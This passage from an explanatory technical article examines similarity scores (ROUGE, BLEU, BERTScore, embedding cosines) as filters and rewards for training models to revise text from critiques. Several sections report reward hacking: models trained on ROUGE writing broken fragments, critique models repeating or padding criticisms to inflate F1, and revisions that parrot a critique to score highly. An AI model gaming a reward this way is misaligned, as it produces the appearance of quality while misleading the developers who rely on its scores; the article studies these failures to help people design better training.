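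The researchers then added a paraphrase of each question to the possible answers. A model that followed the instruction would still have returned the answer, but a model could instead choose the paraphrase because it resembled the question. Myntti and colleagues suspect the cause is the training data, which normally include wrong answers as examples to avoid, but not reworded questions. When they added reworded questions as examples to avoid, the models followed instructions much better, with little effect on other tasks.

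A revision that repeats the critique is the critique filter's equivalent of the reworded question. Training the model to separate such revisions from ones that make the change might work here too, but Myntti and colleagues did not test critiques. A developer with enough labelled revisions for this training could also use them to train a classifier.

### What a cosine value means

A more basic objection is that the cosine itself may be arbitrary. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied simple recommendation models. These models give every user and item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

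Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (2, 3). The dot products are 5 and −1, and the cosine between the items is 0. Dividing the second entry of each item's vector by 10 and multiplying the user's by 10 changes the items to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and the user to (2, 30). The dot products are still 5 and −1, so the model makes the same predictions, but the cosine between the items is now 0.98.

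In matrix form, the model approximates the data X by XABᵀ, and for any invertible diagonal matrix D:

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ABᵀ

One common training method depends only on the product ABᵀ, so it leaves D undetermined and the cosines can take very different values. Another penalises the two sets of vectors separately, which makes the solution unique except for rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues proved this for linear models and expect similar problems in deep networks, but did not demonstrate them.

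*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from training a model on one measure and using it with another. If training already scales every vector to length 1, the freedom to choose D disappears. For such vectors, the cosine and ordinary distance also give the same ranking:

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

Many text embedding models are trained on cosine similarity, so Steck and colleagues' result is probably not the main reason similarity filters fail, though it is a reason to check how a model was trained before relying on its cosine scores.

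The same cosine can indicate different degrees of similarity in different models. Trained networks place their vectors in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts can have a high cosine, and how high depends on the network. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) reports that with the E5 model, 82.6% of the pairs in a standard similarity test reach 0.8, although people rated those pairs on a scale from no similarity to equivalence. A threshold chosen for one model may therefore accept nearly everything with another.

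### Length, topic, copying, format and style

Some features affect a score whether or not the meaning has changed. *Length* is the easiest to analyse. Suppose a revision has n sentences, one of which has the same vector as the critique, while the vectors of the others are at right angles to it and to each other. If all have length 1, the cosine between the critique and the average of the n vectors is:

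(1/n) / (1/√n) = 1/√n

The cosine is 1 for a single sentence and 0.5 for four. Real sentences from one text are more alike, so the cosine falls less, but measurements still show a drop. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) compared a sentence that answers a search query with the same sentence followed by the rest of its document, and the search models gave the sentence alone a higher score. A changed sentence also has less influence on a longer text. In ALEE, each foil altered only one sentence, and accuracy fell by about 15% to 16% from single sentences to paragraphs.

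Like ROUGE F1, embedding scores therefore tend to be higher for short revisions that contain little besides the critique's point. This may have hurt the similarity rule in the 2023 comparison, where choosing the longest revision worked best. ROUGE recall, by contrast, tends to be higher for longer revisions.

*Shared topic* raises the score of every revision of a draft, including an unchanged copy. Much of this increase cancels out in best-of-N selection, but with a fixed threshold, a revision can pass on topic alone. Shared topic similarly misled GPT-4 in ARIES.

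*Copied phrases* bias the choice towards revisions that repeat the critique, as in the asthma example. Rizwan and colleagues measured a similar effect with references. They had a language model write texts that reused a lot of wording but did not summarise the news article. BERTScore rated these texts at least as high as the real summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability a language model assigns to a text, did so in 20%.

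Word overlap can still expose other tricks. UniEval scores a summary using a trained model's answers to yes-or-no questions about it. In tests by He and colleagues, it gave human summaries an average of 0.864, but gave 0.905 to a fake that only described itself as a coherent, consistent and relevant summary. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, scored the human summaries at 0.286 and the fake at 0.126.

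*Format* affects the scores because the same fact can be written in several ways. Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore did not match "5ft 11in" with "1.80 metres", and gave a correct translation a low score. Likewise, if a critique mentions "8%", a revision with "8%" would score higher than one with "0.08". Since critiques are usually plain sentences, prose would probably also score higher than a table with the same facts, but none of these studies tested that.

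Style can matter more to similarity scores than errors do. Hanna and Bojar compared versions of English learners' sentences that still had five errors with fully corrected versions, and the average BERTScore was 0.812. Pairs of correct but independent translations in their other dataset averaged only 0.587. They attribute the gap to style, because both versions of a learner's sentence come from the same original. The datasets differ in other ways, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Critiques also have their own style, so a revision scored on its similarity to a critique gets a higher score if it sounds like a comment on the text.

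### Which way a correct revision should move

All these effects depend on what the critique asks for. The table shows whether a correct revision's wording should be closer to the critique than the draft's, or further from it. An experiment supports each entry marked "measured", while entries marked "reasoning" follow from how critiques and scores work.

| Critique | Example | Correct revision's wording | Basis |
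|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fact that the critique states | "Say that the trial lasted six weeks" | Towards the critique | Reasoning, with indirect support from the experiment on political notes |
| Add something that the critique only names | "Compare this with another method" | Slightly towards | Measured in ARIES, where BM25 beat chance but most of its picks were wrong |
| Remove a claim | "Remove the claim about side effects" | Away | Reasoning |
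| Correct a fact | "The trial began in 2016, not 2015" | Towards if the critique gives only the new fact, away if it gives only the old one, and neither if it gives both | Reasoning for the direction; measured for the weak reaction of embedding scores to numbers |
| Shorten | "Cut this to one sentence" | Neither, or away if the critique quotes what to cut, though the shorter length may raise the score | Reasoning for the wording; measured for length, on search queries |
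| Change the tone | "This sounds too angry" | Away, because the angry words go | Reasoning |
| Vague complaint | "This is unclear" | Neither | Reasoning |

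## What a weak score does to the training data

A filter that makes many mistakes may still be worth using, because similarity scores take almost no compute and the model can always write more revisions. The filter helps more when its score closely tracks what the developer wants. With a weak score, the gain is small, and generating more revisions adds little. The mistakes can also do harm, because they tend to affect the same kinds of revision.

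### What best-of-N selection can gain

Take N revisions of one draft. Let Q be the quality of a revision, with average μ and standard deviation σ across the revisions the model might write. Let Z be its score, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If Q and Z are jointly normal with correlation r, the expected quality of a revision with score z is:

E[Q | Z = z] = μ + rσz

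Best-of-N selection keeps the revision with the highest z. If m_N is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution, then:

expected gain over random choice = r × σ × m_N

The formula also holds if Q measures how fully a revision incorporates the critique. Landesberg (2026) derives the formula in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* and points out that a perfect score would gain σ × m_N. The correlation r is therefore also the share of the possible gain that the filter achieves.

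| Correlation r | Gain with N = 5 (m_N = 1.16) | Gain with N = 20 (m_N = 1.87) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12σ | 0.19σ |
| 0.5 | 0.58σ | 0.93σ |
| 1 | 1.16σ | 1.87σ |

With r = 0.1 and five revisions, the chosen revision's expected quality is at about the 55th percentile of what the model writes. With r = 0.5 and 20 revisions, it is at about the 82nd.

Writing more revisions can't make up for a weak score, because m_N grows very slowly. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that m_N is at most √(2 ln N). A score with r = 0.1 would need an m_N of 5.8, and therefore more than 20 million revisions of each draft, to match what a score with r = 0.5 gains from five revisions.

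Landesberg's measurements suggest that the formula is a good guide. Five model judges rated answers to about 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Among answers to the same prompt, the judges' ratings had correlations of 0.23 to 0.70 with the reference ratings. Each judge achieved a share of the possible gain within about 6 percentage points of its correlation.

The r in the formula has to come from revisions of the same draft. In a larger test with 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's ratings correlated with the reference ratings at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the best of four answers by these ratings achieved 21% of the possible gain, while the formula predicts 27%. Landesberg attributes much of the shortfall to ties, since GPT-5 gave the same rating to about two thirds of the pairs. Embedding scores rarely tie, so this should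 affect them less. In a pilot with 24 prompts, all the candidates came from one model, as they do in a critique filter. The overall correlation there was 0.70, but selection achieved only 2% of the possible gain.

### When the highest scores mislead

The formula assumes that quality rises with the score at the same rate even among the highest scores, which best-of-N selection depends on heavily. With five candidates, the chosen revision scores in the top tenth of the model's revisions 41% of the time, and with 20 candidates, 88% of the time. A correlation calculated over all revisions is weak evidence about how quality relates to the score in that top tenth.

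Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analysed what happens there if the score is true quality plus a random error and quality has an upper limit. The answer depends on how common very large errors are:

- If the errors follow a normal distribution, large ones are so rare that a very high score almost always requires high quality too. Selection keeps improving as N grows.
- If they follow a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are more common, the gain levels off.
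- If they have heavy tails, so that huge errors are fairly common, a very high score is hardly any evidence of quality. The chosen text ends up no better than average.

All three cases assume that errors are equally large for good and bad texts. If errors are largest for the worst texts, bad texts get most of the highest scores, and selection can do worse than choosing at random. In one simulation of this kind, results got worse at large N even though the score's overall rank accuracy was 0.83.

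If a developer keeps the revision most similar to the critique, generating more revisions per draft could plausibly make the training data worse, because some revisions just parrot the critique. Suppose 2% of a model's revisions do this and always get the highest score. Choosing a revision at random would keep a parroted one for 2% of drafts. Choosing the highest-scoring of 5 would keep one for about 10% of drafts, and the highest-scoring of 20 for about 33%.

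Gui and colleagues examined public sets of answers scored by learned reward models and found that such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. But those models learned from judgements of quality, so the result may not apply to a score that only compares wording or topic.

### What a threshold keeps

A filter with a fixed threshold is easier to analyse. Suppose 500 of a developer's 1,000 revisions followed the critique. That share is close to the 49.6% that Scheurer and colleagues measured in 2023 for revisions chosen at random.

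| Filter | Kept, followed the critique | Kept, did not follow it | Total kept | Share that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Weak: passes 60% of those that followed and 50% of the rest | 300 | 250 | 550 | 54.5% |
| Strong: passes 90% of those that followed and 10% of the rest | 450 | 50 | 500 | 90% |

The weak filter discards 200 good revisions to raise the share of good revisions by 4.5 points. A random 550 revisions would have included 275 good ones on average, so selecting by score yields only 25 more.

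If t is the share of good revisions that pass and f is the share of bad ones that pass, then:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × t / f

The weak filter multiplies the odds that a revision followed the critique by 1.2, and the strong one multiplies them by 9. If only 20% of the revisions had followed the critique, the weak filter would raise the share to 23% and the strong one to 69%. The 2023 model judge is closer to the weak filter. It raised incorporation from 49.6% to 57.4%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4.

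Raising the threshold increases precision only if it removes a larger share of the bad revisions than of the good ones. It also leaves fewer examples to learn from. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen, 2026) shows that, for linear regression, stricter filtering of model-generated data does not always reduce prediction error.

### Errors that favour some kinds of revision

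A similarity score's errors depend on the type of critique. If they were random, the 550 revisions that pass the weak filter would be a slightly better sample of the original 1,000. Suppose 800 of the original revisions answer requests to add something, 200 answer requests to remove something, and half of each group followed the critique. The filter passes 70% of the correct additions and 42.5% of the failed ones. For removals, it passes only 20% of the correct revisions but 80% of the failed ones, which still contain the words the critique quotes.

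| | Additions | Removals | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the critique, before filtering | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Followed the critique, after filtering | 280 of 450 (62%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 300 of 550 (54.5%) |

These invented rates give the same totals as the weak filter above. The overall figure still improves slightly, but for removals the filter is much worse than no filter. Correct removals were a fifth of the good revisions before filtering and a fifteenth afterwards. Best-of-N selection keeps one revision for every draft, so it would not reduce the number of removal requests in the data, but it would more often choose a revision that left the unwanted claim in.

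No published study appears to have measured this skew in data filtered by similarity to a critique, so its effect on a trained model is an inference. A model that learns to revise from such data, with the draft and critique as input, would be trained on many examples of adding text, following critiques literally and repeating their wording, but few of deleting text or solving a problem indirectly. A model trained with ILF, which is given only the original input, would be more likely to learn to make the kinds of claims critics wanted removed.

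Researchers have measured comparable skews with other similarity filters. Nguyen (2026), in *VWEN*, built training data for a model that paraphrases Vietnamese sentences, changing them a little or a lot on request. A BERTScore threshold of 0.8 between the original and the paraphrase would have removed every strongly reworded example. Nguyen therefore used BERTScore only to discard pairs below 0.3, and checked meaning with a network trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. That network still accepted some outputs that answered a question instead of rephrasing it.

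The effect on a trained model is clearest in work on images. CLIP is a network that assigns vectors to both images and captions. The developers of LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, used it to discard pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28. Lin, He and colleagues (2023) found in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* that many of the highest-scoring pairs were images with the caption's words printed in them, such as book covers and posters. Erasing the printed text lowered the average similarity from 0.336 to 0.297, while erasing similar areas at random lowered it only to 0.326.

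Lin and colleagues then trained new models on sets of three million image-caption pairs, grouped by how much of their similarity came from text printed in the images. From the set that relied least on printed text to the set that relied most, average similarity rose from 0.319 to 0.376, while the trained model's average result on 38 tasks fell from 0.239 to 0.097. The models became good at reading text in images and worse at recognising what the images showed. A revision that repeats the critique closely resembles an image that spells out its caption.

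Filtering can also remove rare but valid examples. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes how this happens when groups each filter synthetic data by how well it matches their own limited real data. Unusual but correct examples look like errors and are removed, so the data become less varied with each round of training.

Even a perfect filter skews the training data if the model succeeds at some requests more often than others. *CasualSynth* (2026) shows that rejecting failed outputs gives more weight to whatever a model can produce easily. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues told models exactly how many words to add or delete. Two base models, not trained to follow instructions, barely responded to a range of deletion requests, but Qwen3 32B could delete too much and add too little. *More is More* (2024) found that most language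 models it tested tended to add rather than remove, though some made summaries shorter when asked to improve them. The direction of the skew therefore has to be measured for each model.

Some variety is lost before any filtering, and a filter that only chooses among the revisions cannot restore it. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays using an expert's feedback. The models changed the meaning more than the students had in their own revisions, and they moved the essays in a common direction, even when told to make minimal edits.

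Repeated training makes systematic errors more serious than random ones. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied models that train on their own filtered outputs over many rounds. Filtering reduces random variation, so the model may improve at first. In the paper's analysis of linear regression, the model eventually settles on the filter's biased estimate, and a stricter filter changes only how fast it gets there. Experiments with image generation and news summaries showed a similar pattern. ILF can also run for several rounds, so a small bias against deletions could grow.

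### Validating a filter before training

A developer can test a filter on a labelled sample before training on its choices:

1. Sample drafts from the data the filter will process, and have the model write the usual number of revisions for each. Add the unchanged draft as an extra candidate.
2. Classify each critique by type, such as addition, removal or correction, and sample more of the rare types.
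3. Have at least two people judge whether each candidate incorporates the critique, without seeing its score. Record quality separately.
4. Choose the threshold or the number of candidates on half of the drafts, and use the other half for the test.
5. Compare the filter's choices with a random revision, the longest revision and the unchanged draft.
6. Report precision for each type of critique, with an interval, and how the mix of types changed.

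The candidates have to be realistic, because obviously bad ones make any score look better. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the test of GPT-5, the judge's share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 67%, although it was no better at separating similar answers.

The labels need to come from something other than the score being tested. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) describes how researchers used Perspective, an automatic toxicity score, both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models. A model that had learned Perspective's errors could then score well because of them. Labeling more than the final result also helps. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.

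Each comparison in step 5 tests for a different problem. A filter that does no better than random choice is a waste of effort. Choosing the longest revision is a necessary baseline because it beat every other rule in 2023, and because scores can unintentionally favour length. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) warns that reward models often favour length, and that this bias carries over into the data they select. If the unchanged draft often gets the highest score, the filter is rewarding shared wording or topic. The developer should also check whether incorporation drops among the very highest scores, and use fewer candidates if it does.

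For a precision p measured on n independent revisions, an approximate 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 54.5% of 200 accepted revisions followed the critique, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 61%. That includes the 50% expected without a filter, so the filter might be useless. At the same rate, about 460 labelled revisions would be needed to exclude 50%. A serious failure takes fewer labelled examples to detect. If only 20% of 30 accepted removals followed the critique, the interval would run from about 6% to 34%, well below 50%.

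The formula's interval is too narrow when several revisions come from one draft, because their results are not independent. A *bootstrap* avoids this by repeatedly drawing whole drafts at random with replacement, recalculating the precision each time, and reporting the range of the middle 95% of results. *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (2020) describes a method for developers who need a minimum precision. It uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that meets the target except with a small, stated probability.

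The final test of a filter is to train one model on examples the filter selects and another on the same number of random examples. The 2022 experiment on Reddit summaries did not make this comparison, but Nguyen did, with about 8,000 paraphrases per model. The model trained on random pairs succeeded on 54% of requests for strong rewording, compared with 71% for the model trained on pairs that had passed the meaning check.

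## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score

A filter can only choose among texts that a model already writes. Developers can also use a similarity score as a *reward* in *reinforcement learning*, which changes the model itself over many small updates so that its texts score higher. If some odd kind of text scores high for the wrong reason, a filter keeps it whenever it appears, but training makes the model write it more often.

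### Choosing texts and changing the model

Best-of-N selection can make a text at most N times as common as it is in the model's ordinary output, because a text that the model writes with probability p appears among N candidates with probability at most N × p.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Developers usually restrain it with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model writes text y, R(y) the reward and β the weight of the penalty. The total of reward and penalty is then best when the trained model writes y with probability:

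π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the asthma example, the parroting text has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.82 with the critique, and the correct revision has 0.29. Suppose the original model writes one parroting text for every 10,000 correct revisions. Best-of-20 selection would keep the parroting text at most 0.2% of the time. Training to the optimum with β = 0.05 would multiply the odds of parroting by about 47,000, so the model would write nearly five parroting texts for every correct revision.

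Real training stops well short of this optimum and can reinforce only texts that the model writes, but it can move toward the optimum in steps. If a revision that quotes three words of the critique scores higher than one that quotes two, training makes the longer quotation more common, and the next version of the model will sometimes quote four.

Most of the recent experiments below use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer's reward Rᵢ becomes an advantage:

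Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ

R̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Dividing by σ gives two answers with rewards of 0.30 and 0.31 the same advantages as two with rewards of 0 and 1, so a tiny difference in similarity, which may reflect only wording, can affect training as much as a large one.

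In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) compared filtering with training on the same score. Their model reconstructs a short text from the activations, or internal numbers, that another language model produces when it reads the text. They scored eight attempts at each text, mainly by whether a second model could answer questions about the original from the reconstruction. Fine-tuning on only the best attempts, as a filter would, raised the score for details from 0.335 to 0.344. Training on the contrast between the best and worst attempts, using *direct preference optimisation*, raised it to 0.403. This training also raised the share of outputs made up largely of repeated phrases from 0.8% to 4.6%, while the filter left that share about the same.

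### Early attempts to optimise ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained models to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. One model learned only by imitating the reference summaries, one had ROUGE-L as its only reward, and one combined the two. Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10. The ROUGE scores in the table are out of 100.

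| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE scores wrote the worst summaries. Its summary of an article about a Grand Prix broke down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." That summary still had the highest ROUGE-1 of the three written for the article, 50.0 against 41.6 and 44.0, because the fragments contained words from the reference and ROUGE has no penalty for broken grammar. When ROUGE-2 was the reward, summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly. Continuing to train the model to imitate the references, alongside the ROUGE reward, fixed the readability problem and kept about half of the gain in ROUGE-1.

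*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports a similar problem with best-of-N selection on Reddit summaries. Quality peaked at a smaller N, and at a much lower level, with selection by ROUGE than with selection by reward models trained on human comparisons.

ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved. It agreed with people's preferences about 57% of the time when both summaries came from models trained by imitation. For summaries from a better model, trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance, but was still 62% for the reward models. A developer who validates a score before training therefore can't assume it will still work on the trained model's output.

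Reward models have the same weakness in a milder form. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised hard against an early one, its predictions became negatively correlated with people's preferences. But 97% of the time, their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the original summary higher than a version with the participants' roles reversed, a change that ROUGE-1 can miss completely.

### BLEU as a reward for chat answers

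The strongest evidence for similarity rewards comes from *BLEUBERI*. Chang and colleagues first tested how often BLEU gives the higher score to the answer that people prefer. They took about 890 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties, and had other language models write reference answers. With five references per prompt, BLEU matched the human choice 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always picking the longer answer.

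The paper reports 75.6% for its larger reward model in the introduction and 77.6% in the results, so BLEU, at 74.2%, was 1.4 or 3.4 points behind. The results also give 76.7% for a smaller reward model. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so BLEU was at least close. Averaging BLEU with a reward model worked better than using either alone, which suggests that they measure different things. In one example, the answer with the right world population and the requested headings in two languages got the higher BLEU score.

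Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO, with eight answers per prompt. They trained three models on the 5,000 prompts where the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU. For comparison, they trained the same models with the smaller reward model, with random rewards, and by imitating the references. GPT-4.1-mini graded the results on four benchmarks of chat and writing tasks. The table shows the averages.

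| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitation, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward clearly improved all three models. The results were close to those from training with the reward model, better on Llama and worse on both Qwen models. Scoring an answer with BLEU was up to 48 times faster than with the smaller reward model, and collecting extra references from several models for 50,000 prompts cost about $350.

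The last row weakens the case for using BLEU as a reward, but not the case for using references. With the same number of training steps, plain imitation did better than BLEU on both Qwen models and equally well on Llama, so a developer with good references may not need a similarity score.

In a small human evaluation, two of the paper's authors, who had not seen any outputs before, compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. These figures count ties as full wins. Together, they preferred the reward-model answer in 96 of their 240 judgements. Both had a clear preference on only 63 pairs, so at least 57 judgements were ties, which leaves at most 87 wins for the BLEU-trained model. If ties count as half, its win rate was at most 48%. This is compatible with the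 two models being nearly equal, but it doesn't show that the BLEU-trained model was better.

In an automatic check against web search results, the BLEU-trained model scored higher for factual accuracy than the model trained with the reward model on two sets of questions (89.0 to 87.0 and 54.2 to 50.5). The two models tied on a third set.

### The conditions behind that result

Reference quality mattered a great deal. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU agreed with people more than 72% of the time. With one from Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, it agreed 60.9% of the time, less often than simply picking the longer answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references also worked poorly. They were about 4.5 times as long as the answers, and agreement was 69.5%. When Chang and colleagues trained the 7B model on Gemini's references, it averaged 34.6, almost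 the same as with no training, compared with 42.4 for Claude's references and 45.3 for the dataset's own. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, and training cut the model's answers off at 512, so BLEU's brevity penalty probably applied to most answers regardless of content.

The choice of prompts mattered too. In a smaller run with 1,000 prompts, the 7B model averaged 45.3 when trained on prompts where its answers had been least like the references, and 40.7 when trained on random prompts. When trained on prompts where its answers were already most similar, it averaged 33.4, slightly below the untrained model. Perhaps those answers differed from the references mostly in wording, so there was little of value left to learn.

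Chang and colleagues chose mostly writing prompts because BLEU had agreed well with human judgments on writing. BLEU did poorly in mathematics, where the same correct result can take many forms.

Training also lasted only one pass over the prompts. In the 2020 experiments with reward models, results improved under light optimisation and declined under heavy optimisation. Nobody has shown where the decline would begin for BLEU, so the good results may depend on stopping early.

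Training also led the models to open many answers with stock words, a side effect that can't have come from the reward. After BLEU training, the 3B Qwen model opened 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", a word found in fewer than 1% of the references. The version trained with the reward model opened 70.6% of its answers with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplifies habits latent in Qwen. If so, a habit of quoting the critique could spread the same way, even before it raises the reward.

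### Models that got worse, or did not change

Li and colleagues, including Chang, got the opposite result with ROUGE-L and BERTScore. They used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 models on about 29,500 prompts that call for long free-form answers. GPT-4 then rated the answers from 1 to 5. PrefBERT, in the table, is a small network they trained on 19,000 examples to predict how highly an answer would be rated against a reference.

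| Training | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| BERTScore reward | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| Reward model, no reference | 3.79 | 3.99 |
| Imitation of the references | 2.57 | 2.59 |

Training with either similarity reward made both models worse. With BERTScore as the reward, the share of the 1.5B model's answers rated 4 or 5 fell from 49% to under 1% on questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

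The last row probably explains much of the conflict with BLEUBERI, where imitating the references made the models better. Here, the references were Reddit posts, web documents and the output of an older OpenAI model, and the Qwen models had already been trained extensively to follow instructions. Imitating the references made these models much worse, so becoming more similar to a reference often meant writing a worse answer. PrefBERT used the same weak references and still helped, presumably because it was trained to recognize which differences from a reference matter to readers.

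Zhao and colleagues used the exact text that the model had to reconstruct as their reference, so reference quality can't explain their result. They tried choosing the better and worse attempts by BERTScore F1 alone, and compared this with using scores based on questions about the gist or the details.

| Basis for choosing attempts | BERTScore afterwards | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
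| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist questions | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail questions | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on about 18,000 pairs chosen by BERTScore did not even raise BERTScore. The model found no shortcut to a higher score, probably because the attempts with high and low scores did not differ in any consistent way that it could learn. Training on the questions improved the content while BERTScore fell, so a developer who tracked only BERTScore would have rejected the better models. The gains on gist and detail may be somewhat inflated because the same judge model supplied the training scores and the final grades.

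BERTScore can work as well as BLEU as a reward. In BLEUBERI, models trained on each metric with five references averaged 44.2. Results with BERTScore therefore range from a large gain to a large loss, depending on the task, the references and the starting model.

### Rewarding critiques for matching human critiques

A model learned to exploit a similarity reward for critiques in one recent case. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers, critique both and name the better one. Such a model can guess the better answer and still write a poor critique. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, and a 7B model trained for this task did so in 44%.

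The researchers therefore added a reward for critiques that resembled a human expert's critique of the same answers. They did not compare words or embeddings. GPT-5 mini listed the main arguments in each critique and matched them, and the similarity S was the F1 of the matches. With a format error costing −1, the full reward was:

- 0 if the model named the wrong answer
- 1 if it named the right answer and S was 0.5 or less
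- 1 + λ if it named the right answer and S was above 0.5, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1

On 49 hand-labelled critiques, this matching identified the sound ones with 86% accuracy. GPT-5 mini, asked directly whether each critique was correct, was 49% accurate. The sample is small, but the gap is large and is another sign of how much a good reference helps.

The first version of the reward used recall instead of F1, and the model learned to write too many criticisms. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results fell. If the human critique makes two points, a model that lists twenty, including those two, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18.

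F1 stopped this, but in longer runs the model began to repeat the same criticism. Its responses became very long and the similarity reward kept rising, while it named the better answer less often. Repetition can raise F1 if the matching step counts every repeat as a new match. Suppose the model makes one point that matches and one that doesn't, and the human critique has two points. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is 0.5, which earns no bonus. If the model makes the matching point three times, precision rises to 0.75 and F1 to 0.6, which earns the bonus. BLEU prevents this by letting each n-gram in the reference match only once. Wang and colleagues prevented it by telling GPT-5 mini to check for repeated arguments first.

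Two other measures helped. The researchers withheld the similarity reward when the model misjudged an answer. Without this rule, average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 62.8%. (The paper prints the first figure as 64.8%, which does not match its seven individual results.) They also trained a second network to predict the reward where no human critique existed. Its accuracy declined as the main model's critiques changed, so they kept retraining it on new ones.

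With these fixes, the similarity reward raised average accuracy above the 61.6% reached without it. The critiques also became more useful for revision. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised answers using only the critiques, its programs passed 87.2% of a set of coding tests, compared with 82.3% when the critiques came from a model trained on verdicts alone.

*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem as with recall, in a model that names the emotions of people in videos. The reward compared the model's list of emotions with a reference list and ignored synonyms, so extra words barely lowered the reward and sometimes produced a match. The model learned to write long, redundant lists. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a penalty, such as the length of the reference list divided by the length of the model's list when the model's was longer. This ended the overlong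 lists, and the accuracy score fell only from 68.39 to 67.79.

### Why a critique is a worse target than a reference

All the successes above came from comparing a text with an example of what it should be. Even Wang and colleagues compared critiques with other critiques. A model that maximised such a score perfectly would therefore copy the reference. If the score instead compared a revision with its critique, the model would end up copying the critique.

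A model that revises can also see the critique in its prompt and copy it word for word. In BLEUBERI, by contrast, the model could not see the reference while writing, so it could raise its BLEU score only by getting better at predicting what a good answer contains. Training could reinforce an existing habit of copying, since GPT-4 reused the critique's wording in about half of its edits in ARIES. A model trained without the critique in its prompt, as in ILF, could not copy it directly, but it could still learn phrases that critics tend to use, such as "the summary should mention".

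The fixes for other rewards don't transfer easily. A penalty for copied words would also penalize a correct addition, such as "the trial lasted six weeks". With a lexical score, it would cancel the reward, because the score measures only shared words. Scoring only the edit doesn't prevent copying either. In the asthma example, a model could leave the draft unchanged and paste the critique at the end. The inserted words would then match the critique exactly, giving a ROUGE-1 F1 of 1.00, while the correct revision's edit scores 0.36.

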